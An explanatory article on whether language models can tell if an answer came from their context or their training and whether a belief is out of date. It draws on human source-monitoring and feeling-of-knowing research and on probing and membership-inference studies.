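# How language models track the source and age of what they know

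## What would it mean for a language model to know where and when it learned something?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its answers can draw on the text its developers trained it on, a document or message in the current session, or something the model itself wrote earlier. People face a similar problem in judging where a memory came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. Judging how good one's own memory is is called metamemory. In a language model, the problem of telling sources apart becomes visible when two possible sources give different answers.

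In an invented example, a user pastes in a page from a port authority's website and asks who chairs the authority. The chair is Marta Lind on the page but Jonas Reuter in the model's training text. The page is undated, and the conversation doesn't include today's date. The model answers "Marta Lind".

That may well be right, since Lind may have succeeded Reuter after the training text ended. But the page could also be old, and Reuter may have succeeded Lind, or both could have left by now. To work out which is true, a model needs at least four abilities, and it can have some without the others.

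The model would have to tell whether information came from its context or its training. The context is the text of the current session: instructions, messages, documents, search results and the model's own replies so far. Trained knowledge (often called "parametric knowledge" in papers) is information stored during training in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes. The wording of an answer does not show which source produced it. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Context or Knowledge*. When asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether it has just read "The capital of France is Paris" or a sentence about melting snow. They then ask the model where its answer came from and call the reply a source report.

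The model would also have to distinguish its own words from the user's. Suppose that earlier in the session it had given the name "Jonas Reuter" from training. The name would now be in the context alongside the pasted page and look like a second piece of evidence, though it would add nothing to what the model had learned in training. If the user had typed the name, it would have been independent evidence.

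The model also needs a sense of the current date. A page dated "March 2025" helps only if the model can estimate how long ago that was. Even if it knows exactly where it learned a fact and what today's date is, it would still have to notice that its belief may be stale, meaning true when someone wrote the training text but false now. How likely that is depends on the kind of fact. Port authorities change their chairs every few years, while France has kept its capital for a long time.

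### How information gets into a model

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how developers show the model the opening of a passage, have it predict the next token (a word or part of one), and adjust its parameters slightly so that it would give the token that actually followed a higher probability next time. After "New Orleans is in", for example, the model should give "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. Developers repeat this over an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents from many different years, often with no date attached.

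Next, in post-training, developers train the model further to behave as an assistant, for instance by having people rate its answers and making highly rated ones more probable. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) on "large, diverse datasets" and then gave it "substantial post-training".

Post-training can teach a model facts, such as the current year, as well as how to behave. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, fragments such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether a past-tense verb came next. The year at which the preferred tense flips is an implied "now", and it already followed the data during pretraining. The models did much worse when asked for the year directly. At the end of pretraining, the smaller model's answers to ten such prompts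 averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first step of post-training, all ten answers were 2023. The same model therefore learned one sense of the present from the grammar of its pretraining text and another from post-training.

The parameters normally stay frozen after post-training. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a standard model carries no memory from one session to the next, so what it learns from its context is temporary. In the port example, it retains the name Lind only until the conversation ends, but Reuter remains until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

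A model's training cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a training cutoff of June 2026, a release date of September 1, 2026, and retirement no sooner than September 1, 2027. People will therefore be able to use the model until at least fourteen months after its training data ends, and it will have no information about appointments, resignations or elections in that period unless the context supplies it. A model's knowledge can also be less complete and reliable in the months just before its cutoff. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained on data up to July 2025, but its knowledge is most extensive and reliable through February 2025. Such gaps between stated and effective cutoffs are common.

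### Why next-word training can leave out the source

For a training text made of tokens $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n$, pretraining adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$-\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Each term in the training loss is the penalty for giving a low probability to the token that came next, given the tokens before it. No term refers to the author, the website or the date. These matter only if they appear in the preceding text or the model can infer them from it, and if they help predict the next token.

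Suppose the words "The chair of the port authority is" occur 1,000 times in the training data, followed by Reuter 700 times and Lind 300 times, and nothing earlier in those documents hints at their date. The lowest average loss on the name is about 0.61 (using natural logarithms), achieved by predicting Reuter with probability 0.7 and Lind with probability 0.3. A perfect internal record of which training documents were recent would not lower that loss, because the text before the name gives no clue to whether the current document is one of them. If every document instead began with its year, and the year determined the name, the loss on the name could fall to zero, and training would reward associating names with years.

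Real text lies between these two cases. Vocabulary, formatting and passing mentions of events are all clues to a document's age and origin, and a model that uses them will predict the next word better. So the argument shows only that next-word training doesn't require a record of where and when the model learned something, and such a record may still form.

Developers can also change the incentive. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, observe that ordinary pretraining treats all documents as equivalent samples, so a meme ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") counts the same as a biography of Apple's Tim Cook. They put each document's web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched a standard model's average test performance while using 33% less data. Scrambled domain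 names worked too, which suggests that the benefit came mainly from grouping documents by source. The idea has moved beyond small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a recent open model, describes a similar prefix with content type, language, domain and source.

None of this teaches a model to name its sources. Gao and colleagues computed the loss only on the document's own tokens, excluding the domain name, so their model learned to use a source label but was not trained to produce one. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) describe ordinary models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they know. Using invented biographies, they got a model to cite its training documents only by inserting document identifiers into the training text and then training the model to cite them.

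The gains from labels can also be modest. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) studied questions whose answer depends on the country, such as when the school year starts, which is September in the United States but not in Australia. They trained models on news articles with and without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent, then supplied the location to both kinds of model when asking the questions. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with labels shifted towards the locally correct answers on 24.1% of paired questions, compared with 21.4% for the model trained without them. Dates pose the same kind of problem, because different answers are correct at different times.

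### Reading the internal state

As a model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations, which change with every word while the model's parameters stay fixed. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations alone. To look for source information, a researcher might record activations from several hundred answers that came from a document and several hundred that came from training, fit the probe on some of them, and test it on the rest.

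Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC (some papers write AUC), the chance that the probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three answers came from a document, with probe scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two came from training, with scores of 0.6 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a document answer with a training answer. The document answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.5 to all five would leave it at 0.83, even though a cutoff of 0.5 would then label every answer "from the document".

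A probe can score well without measuring what it was built to measure. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". They had picked up something that only correlated with truth in the original data. A probe for "old fact" could fail in the same way by picking up the topic, since some topics are more common in older text than in newer text.

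Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe's success establishes only a correlation between activations and a property. Testing whether the model uses that information usually requires intervening on the activations and observing the output.

### Readable, reported, used

Evidence about whether a model tracks sources and dates therefore comes in three grades. The information may be *readable*, meaning that a probe or another measurement can recover it from the model's internal state. The model may be able to *report* it when asked. Or the model may *use* it, so that the information changes the answer. In the port authority example, a probe might separate "Lind, from the page" from "Reuter, from training". When asked, the model might correctly reply that it took the name from the page. If there are signs that the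 page is old, the model might answer "Reuter" or advise the user to check.

Information can be readable from a model's activations even when its answers don't reflect it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its activations distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

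That result is easy to overinterpret, because in the same study the difference between the scores the model gave to YES and NO just before answering already ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The scores were in roughly the right order but all on the YES side of the threshold, like the five shifted scores above. Correcting this shift with a single number raised accuracy to 81%. Much of what other papers call hidden knowledge may be shallow in the same way, so researchers should check the output scores before claiming a gap between what a model holds and what it reports.

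Other comparisons support the same conclusion, though they have weaknesses. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, could classify the capabilities a query calls for. For 29.6% of queries, a probe got all three labels right and the model's written answer did not; the reverse was true for 3.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learns from labelled data, while the model saw only four examples. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Across fourteen models, reports of having an answer on the tip of the tongue ranged from 4 to 1,468 per model, while the paper's behavioural count ranged only from 132 to 521. How often a model makes such reports seems to depend more on its model family than on its state at the time.

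A model can also report its source correctly without access to how it produced the answer. For example, if it replies "from the document" whenever there is a document, it will often be correct. *Don't Ask* (2026) examines models' numeric ratings of their own internal states. It found that changing a state did change its rating, but the rating often followed a different state more closely than the one the model was asked to rate. It concludes that a self-report should not serve as a measure unless someone has shown that it tracks the state as it was before the question.

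Whether a model relies on a source when it answers has to be tested separately from whether it can report that source. Afendulev and colleagues found a pattern in the stored activations that they could edit after an answer to reverse nearly every source report. Making the same kind of edit while the model was still answering changed which source supplied the answer in 51% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the direction. Reporting a source and relying on it therefore seem to share some, but not all, of their machinery, at least on short factual questions.

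### What "belief" means for a model

Philosophers have not settled whether language models have beliefs at all, so it may be wrong to speak of a model's stale beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes storing information in internal states from believing it, much as a library can hold a fact without believing it. To test for belief, Herrmann and Levinstein would look inside the model for a representation that is accurate, coherent across rewordings, uniform across subjects, and used when the model produces its output. They leave open whether any current model has one.

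A thinner notion of belief is enough for questions about source and age. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it has that belief predicts its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026) applied this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by posing 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some of the prompts and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, so the word "belief" is more useful for some models than for others.

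In this sense, a model believes that Reuter chairs the port authority if that assumption predicts how it will answer when someone rephrases the question, asks whom to write to, or requests a draft invitation to the chair. Having such a belief doesn't tell us whether the model is conscious. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a change of context easily modifies a model's beliefs. If a user pastes in the page, the model may address the invitation to Lind, but in a new session without the page it will name Reuter again.

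## How do people judge where a memory came from and whether to trust it?

Someone who hears on the radio that Marta Lind chairs the port authority may remember her name a year later but not the broadcast. They can often still work out where the name came from. The main account of how people do this is the source-monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out in *Source Monitoring*.

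According to the framework, memories carry no label for their source, so people infer the source from a memory's content. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists the main kinds of evidence: details of time and place, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of the person's own mental work, such as reasoning or imagining. If a memory of a news story includes a voice but no pictures, the story probably came from the radio.

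People can make these judgements quickly and almost automatically, but at other times they deliberately compare a memory with what else they know. They may doubt that an event happened if a companion remembers the day differently, or become surer of it after finding a train ticket in a coat pocket.

People also guess the source that best fits the content. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, someone decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it matches the paper's politics. These guesses work well only when sources behave as expected. Because people can guess correctly without remembering the reading itself, a correct answer doesn't prove that they remember the source.

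The source of a belief may be unclear even when a person first learns it. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* gives the example of someone who watches a weather report and comes to believe that it will rain. That belief could be based on the map, the presenter's words or the viewer's own inference. People seem to store most beliefs without noting a source. They may consider a speaker's reliability when deciding what to believe, but still not store who the speaker was.

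### Telling what one perceived from what one imagined

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye had worked out an important part of this account in 1981. They studied how people separate what they perceived from what they produced in their own minds, which they called reality monitoring. *Qualities of the unreal* (Schooler et al., 1986) describes their model, in which perceived events should leave more sensory detail and more information about place and time, while imagined events should leave more traces of the thinking that produced them.

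These differences hold only on average, so a vivid daydream can pass for a real event. Errors should therefore be more common when the two kinds of memory are more alike. Garrison and colleagues cite an experiment in which people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to later mistake an imagined word for one they had heard if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own.

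Having produced something oneself can also help a person identify where a memory came from. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, had students take turns saying single words in conversation while other students listened. The speakers later found it easier to separate their own words from their partner's than the listeners did to separate the two speakers' words.

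Garrison and colleagues studied the errors themselves, using 45 adults and 288 familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy" and "bacon and eggs". In each of eight blocks, participants studied 24 pairs. Some pairs were complete, and others were missing the second word ("Laurel and ..."), which participants had to supply. They read the pairs in half of the blocks and heard them in the other half. After each pair, they said the whole pair either aloud or silently.

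After each block, the participants took a test in which they saw or heard the first word of every pair they had just studied, mixed with the first words of 12 new pairs. For each word, they had to decide whether they had perceived the second word of the pair, had imagined it, or had not met the pair before.

Participants recognised word pairs better when they had supplied the second word themselves (89.8%) than when they had been shown the complete pair (82.8%), after subtracting the rate at which they wrongly called new pairs old. Yet when they misjudged where a word had come from, they more often credited their own word to the outside world than the reverse. People can thus remember a word they supplied very well and still be wrong about its source.

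Garrison and colleagues took all of a person's errors on imagined words and calculated what share were "perceived" rather than "new", because a simple count would have mixed up source errors with forgetting. If someone got ten imagined words wrong and called six of them "perceived", the share would be 60%. Twelve participants made no errors in at least one condition, so the main analysis of errors covers the other 33, but the same bias appeared with everyone included.

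Participants judged sources more accurately for pairs they had spoken aloud than for pairs they had only thought. They were less accurate for pairs they had heard than for pairs they had read. Garrison and colleagues had predicted the difference between hearing and reading, because a word said in one's head is more like a heard word than a printed one.

The outward bias may arise because people expect to remember the effort of producing something, so when a memory contains no trace of that effort, they conclude it came from somebody else. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect.

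### Source amnesia, unconscious plagiarism and misinformation

In source amnesia, a person remembers a fact but has forgotten how they learned it. Older adults have particular trouble remembering sources. Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) raise the possibility that ageing harms memory for sources more than other memory, which would mean that people can forget a fact and its source at different rates.

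In unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, a person attributes a memory to the wrong source rather than lacking a source for it. A songwriter might remember a melody from an old record and mistake it for their own new idea, which is the opposite of the usual error in the word-pair experiment. Johnson and colleagues include cryptomnesia among the phenomena that their framework should explain.

The misinformation effect usually involves two outside sources. In a typical experiment, people watch an event and then read an account of it that contains false details. When asked later what they saw, they are less accurate than people who read no false details. They may be correctly remembering a detail from the account rather than from the event.

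The wording of a memory test can greatly change its results. According to *And that's the way it was?*, a thesis on eyewitness accuracy, Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson reported in 1989 that the effect vanished when participants chose a source for each detail instead of answering yes or no. The participants evidently had information about the source that they did not use until they were asked about it.

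That result comes from favourable conditions, because participants read the misleading text immediately after the event, while real witnesses may testify years later. Other experiments have found that false details impair memory for the original ones, so confusion about sources probably explains only part of the effect. As the link between a claim and its source weakens over time, people may also start to believe something they had first dismissed because of who said it.

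### The feeling of knowing

To judge whether to trust a memory, people also need a sense of how good it is. Psychologists have often studied this through the feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows an answer one can't currently recall. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested the accuracy of this feeling in two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants. People predicted whether they would recognise answers they had failed to recall, and their predictions were fairly accurate.

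Hart proposed that people have a memory monitor, which detects whether an item is in storage even when they can't retrieve it. This would save them from searching for things they had never learned. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares such a monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which lists the files without opening them.

Koriat argued that people have no such directory and instead try to retrieve the answer. Fragments come to mind, such as its first letter, a related word, or the occasion on which they last heard it. The more fragments come to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling of knowing. People can't directly check whether the fragments are correct.

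To test this, Koriat showed 30 students 40 meaningless strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, the students named colours for about 18 seconds, then reported as many of the letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but lost all the points for that string if they reported any wrong one, which discouraged guessing. They then rated their chance of picking out the string from eight options, from 0 to 100, before trying to do so.

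| Letters reported | Average feeling of knowing (0–100) | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

Both the feeling of knowing and actual recognition rose with the number of letters people reported. Koriat then compared strings with the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. Strings with more wrong letters had a higher average feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons, but worse recognition in 15 of 19.

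The feeling was still a useful guide, because 88.8% of the letters that students reported were correct. Koriat measured how useful it was by comparing the ratings for pairs of strings from the same student, one recognised and one not. The recognised string had the higher rating in about 78% of the pairs without a tie. This corresponds to an average gamma of 0.55, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

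Two unusual trials show how an error about the source can produce a strong feeling of knowing. Two students each reported four letters that were all wrong, yet their ratings averaged 90. Both had given the string from the previous trial, so they had seen the letters but were wrong about when.

If the feeling of knowing is accurate only because most of what comes to mind is right, it should be unreliable on questions that tend to bring wrong answers to mind. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) sorted general knowledge questions by how often people gave an answer and how often that answer was correct. On questions that tended to draw wrong answers, a stronger feeling of knowing did not predict better recognition of the correct answer, and sometimes predicted worse. The capital of Australia is a familiar example, since "Sydney" comes easily to many people who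 don't know that it is Canberra. Outdated beliefs cause the same problem, because a former chair's name may come to mind as easily as it did when it was the correct answer.

A question can make people feel that they know the answer before any part of it comes to mind. In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) propose that familiar wording affects this feeling early on. The amount of information that comes to mind affects it later, but only if the question seemed familiar enough for the person to keep searching.

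### Acting on what one knows about one's memory

Such feelings matter because people act on them. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide the mind into an object level, where learning and remembering take place, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. The meta-level monitors the object level by receiving information from it, and controls it by sending back information that changes what it does. They compare monitoring and control to listening and speaking on a telephone.

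A student who can't recall an answer but feels close to it is monitoring their memory, and they exercise control if that feeling leads them to keep searching. Nelson and Narens report that people with a stronger feeling of knowing search for longer before they give up.

Poor monitoring can therefore lead to poor decisions. In one of their experiments, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would get it right in the coming test. They then recalled 49% of the items. This is a failure of calibration, the agreement between how confident people are and how often they are right. Nelson and Narens measure calibration separately from ranking, since someone can rank their memories perfectly from most to least reliable and still be too confident about all of them.

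Consistent judgements can also be inaccurate. In early experiments, Nelson and Narens showed people number-word pairs, then asked which ones they were more likely to recognise later. People gave nearly the same answers when asked again, but their answers hardly predicted what they went on to recognise. Nelson and Narens compared this to a fun-house mirror, which always gives the same distorted reflection.

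The participants had barely learned the pairs. In a follow-up, one group saw each pair once and took the test immediately. Their feelings of knowing were positively related to recognition in 63% of cases, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Another group studied until they had recalled every pair correctly once, then took the test three weeks later. For them, the figure was 86%. Nelson and Narens concluded that people can't monitor a memory well if they never stored it properly.

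For this reason they treat people's reports about their own memory as data to explain, rather than as descriptions of what goes on inside, much as a specialist in optics studies a telescope to find out where it distorts the view.

### Working out how old a memory is

In *Memory for the time of past events*, a review of the research, Friedman (1993) concluded that human memory has no single, natural code for time. People have to construct the chronology of their past each time they need it, although they commonly feel that their memories are in chronological order.

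People can judge how long ago something happened from the memory itself, for example by assuming that a faint memory is older than a vivid one. They can also work out the date from details they remember, such as the weather, where they were living, or which job they had. Sometimes they know the order of two events because the later one reminded them of the earlier one when it happened. For example, someone who hears that Lind has replaced Reuter also learns that Reuter came first.

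Friedman's review found much more support for the idea that people date memories by landmarks than for the idea that they judge by how strong a memory is. In *Development of Temporal-Reconstructive Abilities*, Friedman and Lyon (2005) describe a study in which adults were asked when an earthquake had struck, about nine months after it happened. Many worked out the time of day by remembering that the earthquake came close to a routine event such as lunch.

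Landmarks help only if people remember something that connects to them. Friedman and Lyon had 86 children aged 4 to 13 watch two classroom demonstrations just before or just after Halloween. One demonstration included deliberate clues to the season, such as autumn leaves and a Halloween mask. Three months later, the leaves were the only planted clue that more than a third of the children recalled. When simply asked to describe the demonstrations, almost none of the children mentioned when they had taken place. By age six, children could often interpret clues to when an event happened, but many lacked the memories they needed.

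The strength of a memory is a rougher guide to its age, and it may stop helping fairly soon. In *Memory for the Time of "60 Minutes" Stories and News Events*, Friedman and Huttenlocher (1997) report asking people to date stories from the television programme *60 Minutes* and events in the news. People could tell apart the ages of stories that had aired in the last month or two, but could hardly do so for older ones. They dated news events accurately across the whole period, presumably because major events are easier to connect to other things they know.

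More recent work gives elapsed time a larger role. *Distance- rather than location-based temporal judgments are more accurate during episodic recall* found that people in a real-world task were better at judging how long ago something happened than at placing it at a particular time. Friedman's later studies also showed people relying on a general impression of age when they had no landmarks or had to answer very quickly. But neither method requires a date stored with the memory, and *Time in autobiographical memory* (Friedman, 2004) again found no support for a uniform time-tagging mechanism.

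### What carries over to language models

The human evidence suggests that a system can identify sources without storing a label for each one. A language model might therefore infer whether information came from a document or from training, even if training stored no labels, as long as the two leave different traces in its activations. Researchers can test this directly, and can give a model the same kind of word-pair task used with people.

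As the source-monitoring framework predicts, people confuse sources more often when the sources resemble each other, such as when they imagine words in someone else's voice. If a model infers sources in a similar way, it should make more errors when, for example, a user writes in the model's own style. Similarity should not affect a model that simply names the document as the source whenever there is one.

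Long before today's language models, Koriat noted that his account suited connectionist models of memory. These are networks of simple units in which a cue retrieves stored information directly, without a separate directory. Language models are much larger networks with the same broad property. If Koriat's account applies to them, their confidence should depend partly on how readily an answer becomes available, whether or not it is right.

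But the comparison does not extend to how the knowledge was acquired. People can sometimes recollect the occasion on which they learned a fact, including the room, the voice or the page. They can also know a fact without recollecting the occasion. *Who Said What?* describes this distinction as remembering versus knowing. A model's trained knowledge resembles knowing in this sense, because pretraining left no episode of reading that the model can recollect.

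A model that names Jonas Reuter from training therefore can't search its memory for the web page that supplied the name. It has to rely on whatever traces training left in the parameters, or guess from the content, like the reader who guesses the newspaper from its politics. If the name came from a page in the context, the model can process that page again when someone asks about the source.

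## Can a model tell whether its answer came from the prompt or from training?

To train a probe for sources, researchers need answers whose source they already know. Ordinary questions don't provide such answers, because the same answer could come from either the document or the model's training.

One way to tell the two sources apart is to make them disagree. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) first had models complete statements about people, places and products, and counted each answer as trained knowledge even if it was wrong. They then put a contradictory statement before the same question, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan". If the model answered "Japan", it was using the context, and if it answered "the USA", it was using its training. They chose false answers to which the model gave a very low probability, so "Japan"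 was unlikely to have come from training.

A probe on the models' activations predicted whether the answer would come from the prompt or from training with up to 87% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result came from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, just after it had processed the relation in the question ("is a citizen of"). The probe had not been trained on the kinds of relations in the test, so it had learned something more general than a list of countries. As expected, probes on the first token of the prompt scored about 50%, because the model had not yet reached the part that contradicted its training.

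These probes learned only from conflicts, though. How a model settles a conflict is a separate question, and many answers don't involve one.

### Answers with only one possible source

Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid conflicts by building a dataset, AttriWiki, in which only one source should be able to supply each answer. Suppose a Wikipedia passage names Mary Shelley as the author of *Frankenstein*. They first test whether the model can supply her name when the prompt doesn't contain it. They ask a direct question, set up a dialogue that stops just before a speaker gives the name, and cut the passage off just before the name appears. If the model produces "Mary Shelley" in any of the three tests, they count the name as known.

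They then have another model rewrite the passage without the known name and add an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", which the model being studied has to complete from memory. If the model being studied failed all three tests, the name stays in the passage and the model has to read it there. They remove some other name from those passages so that the deletion doesn't reveal the source.

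Boer and colleagues used 20,000 Wikipedia pages to make 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored their probes by macro F1, which averages the results for the two sources and falls from a perfect 1.0 when a probe misses cases or raises false alarms. A linear probe that combined several layers scored 0.91 to 0.92 on the first token of the answer, while a probe confined to the final layer scored only about 0.84. The best probes reached 0.95 to 0.96 on the last token of the name. The upper-middle layers were the most useful.

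Some of the probes' performance could come from the wording of the passages. Names that a model knows tend to appear in different kinds of text from names it doesn't, and classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68. The probes scored much higher, so they must also have used something besides the wording.

Boer and colleagues also applied the AttriWiki probe, without retraining it, to two existing question sets: SQuAD, where the model answers from a supplied paragraph, and WebQuestions, where it gets no paragraph and has to use memory. The probe identified the source correctly for 94% to over 99% of answers, depending on the model and the set. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that detected only whether a paragraph was present would score 100% on both sets.

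Three further tests are more informative:

- When they paired questions the model could answer from memory with unrelated paragraphs, the probe still attributed 92% of answers to memory. It was therefore not just detecting a paragraph.
- When the unrelated paragraph happened to contain the answer's exact words, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 72.4%. A more complex probe fell to 54.1%, close to guessing. Both were partly responding to the answer's presence in the prompt. (Nobody checked that the paragraphs were truly irrelevant, so some of these "errors" may be correct.)
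- When the model knew the answer and the paragraph also supplied it, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context.

In AttriWiki, every memory case involves a fact the model knows and every context case involves one it doesn't, so a probe could succeed by detecting familiarity. The last result counts against this explanation, because a probe that detected familiarity would have attributed these known facts to memory. Boer and colleagues also conclude that models mostly use the context when both sources are available. That may be true, but the only evidence here is the probe's own output, and there is no independent record of which source those answers came from.

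Errors were more common when the model used the wrong source. When a question required memory but the probe indicated that the model had relied on a misleading passage, errors were up to about 70% more common. They were about 30% more common when a question required the passage and the model relied on memory instead. Many answers were still wrong even when the model used the right source. Staff could therefore use a source probe on a company's chatbot to choose which answers to check against company policy, but not to determine which answers were true.

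### When the document and memory agree

Many AI products search for documents and put them in the model's context before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents often come from the same websites as the training data. If the port authority's page and the training text both name Jonas Reuter, the answer "Jonas Reuter" will match the page whether or not the model used it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *The Attribution Blind Spot* and tried to solve it by looking inside the model.

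They call their method computational reality monitoring, borrowing the psychologists' term. It runs the model twice, once with a passage in the context and once without, and compares the activations at the last token of the prompt. For each layer $\ell$ it computes one number:

$$s_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{with}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}}) \cdot v_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of activations at that layer, and $v_\ell$ is the direction along which the differences varied most across a sample of 100 passages. The number $s_\ell$ measures how far the passage moved the model's internal state along that direction. A simple classifier takes these numbers, roughly 10 to 20 per passage, and predicts whether the passage was in the model's training data. This method assumes that a familiar passage changes the internal state differently from a new one.

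Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the classifier separated "seen" from "unseen" passages with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95. Yu and colleagues compared it with likelihood-based methods, which work because models tend to assign higher probability to text they trained on. The best of these methods scored 0.55 to 0.60 on the same passages.

That gap exaggerates the benefit of running the model twice. Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the final-layer activations from the passage alone, without a second run. It scored 0.72 to 0.83 and beat their own method on both Llama models. Much of the improvement over likelihood therefore seems to come simply from using the model's activations.

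A model that saw a passage in training may not use that memory to answer, as Yu and colleagues themselves stress. It can read the familiar passage from its context instead. When a passage is new, the model can still recall something similar from training. Even a perfect detector of familiar passages would therefore show only that the model could have answered from memory.

### Exposure to a text, or the age of the text?

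It isn't clear that the method detects familiar passages either. The main test used WikiMIA, a dataset of Wikipedia text. Yu and colleagues date its "seen" passages to before 20 March 2017 and its "unseen" ones to after 1 February 2018, so a classifier could label every passage correctly by working out its age.

The labels may not be correct for these models. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives different dates for WikiMIA, with the unseen pages starting in January 2023, and says the dataset suits only models trained between its two dates. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so on either set of dates they may have trained on some of the passages labelled "unseen". If they did, the labels still show how old a passage is but don't reliably show whether the model saw it in training.

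The two groups are easy to tell apart without a language model. Das and colleagues trained a classifier that used only how often each word appeared in a passage. With a threshold at which it wrongly labelled 5% of the newer passages as seen, it correctly identified 94.7% of the older ones. The best published method that used a language model had identified 43.2%. Even a rule based only on the latest date mentioned in the passage identified 52.3%.

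Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, tested whether age explained the results of a likelihood method, using Pythia models because their training data is public. On WikiMIA, the method had an AUROC close to 0.7. They then replaced the seen passages with other older Wikipedia text that the developers had held out of training, so that the models had trained on neither group. The method still wrongly identified the older group as training data, with an AUROC of 0.7. When they compared seen and unseen Wikipedia text from the same period, the AUROC fell to about 0.5.

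Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods for telling Wikipedia passages a model had seen in training from ones it hadn't. When both sets came from the same period, the best method scored 0.58 against the largest Pythia model. After they replaced the unseen passages with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the best score rose to 0.80. The model and the source of the seen passages were the same in both comparisons.

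Yu and colleagues did not report a swap of this kind for their own method. They did check whether it was picking up on topics by matching each seen passage with the unseen passage closest to it in subject. The AUROC changed by less than 0.06 in the three models they tried. But matching by topic doesn't remove the difference in age. Articles about a 2016 storm and a 2019 storm have nearly the same topic, yet their dates, names and phrasing would still distinguish them. The AUROC also fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the labels at random, but that only rules out overfitting.

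They also scored well, 0.84 to 0.97, on a set of book passages. The unseen books in that set all first appeared in 2023 or later, and the word-counting classifier scored 0.91 on it. WikiMIA-24, an updated Wikipedia set, moves the date boundary but keeps the same way of collecting passages, so it probably has the same flaw, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes.

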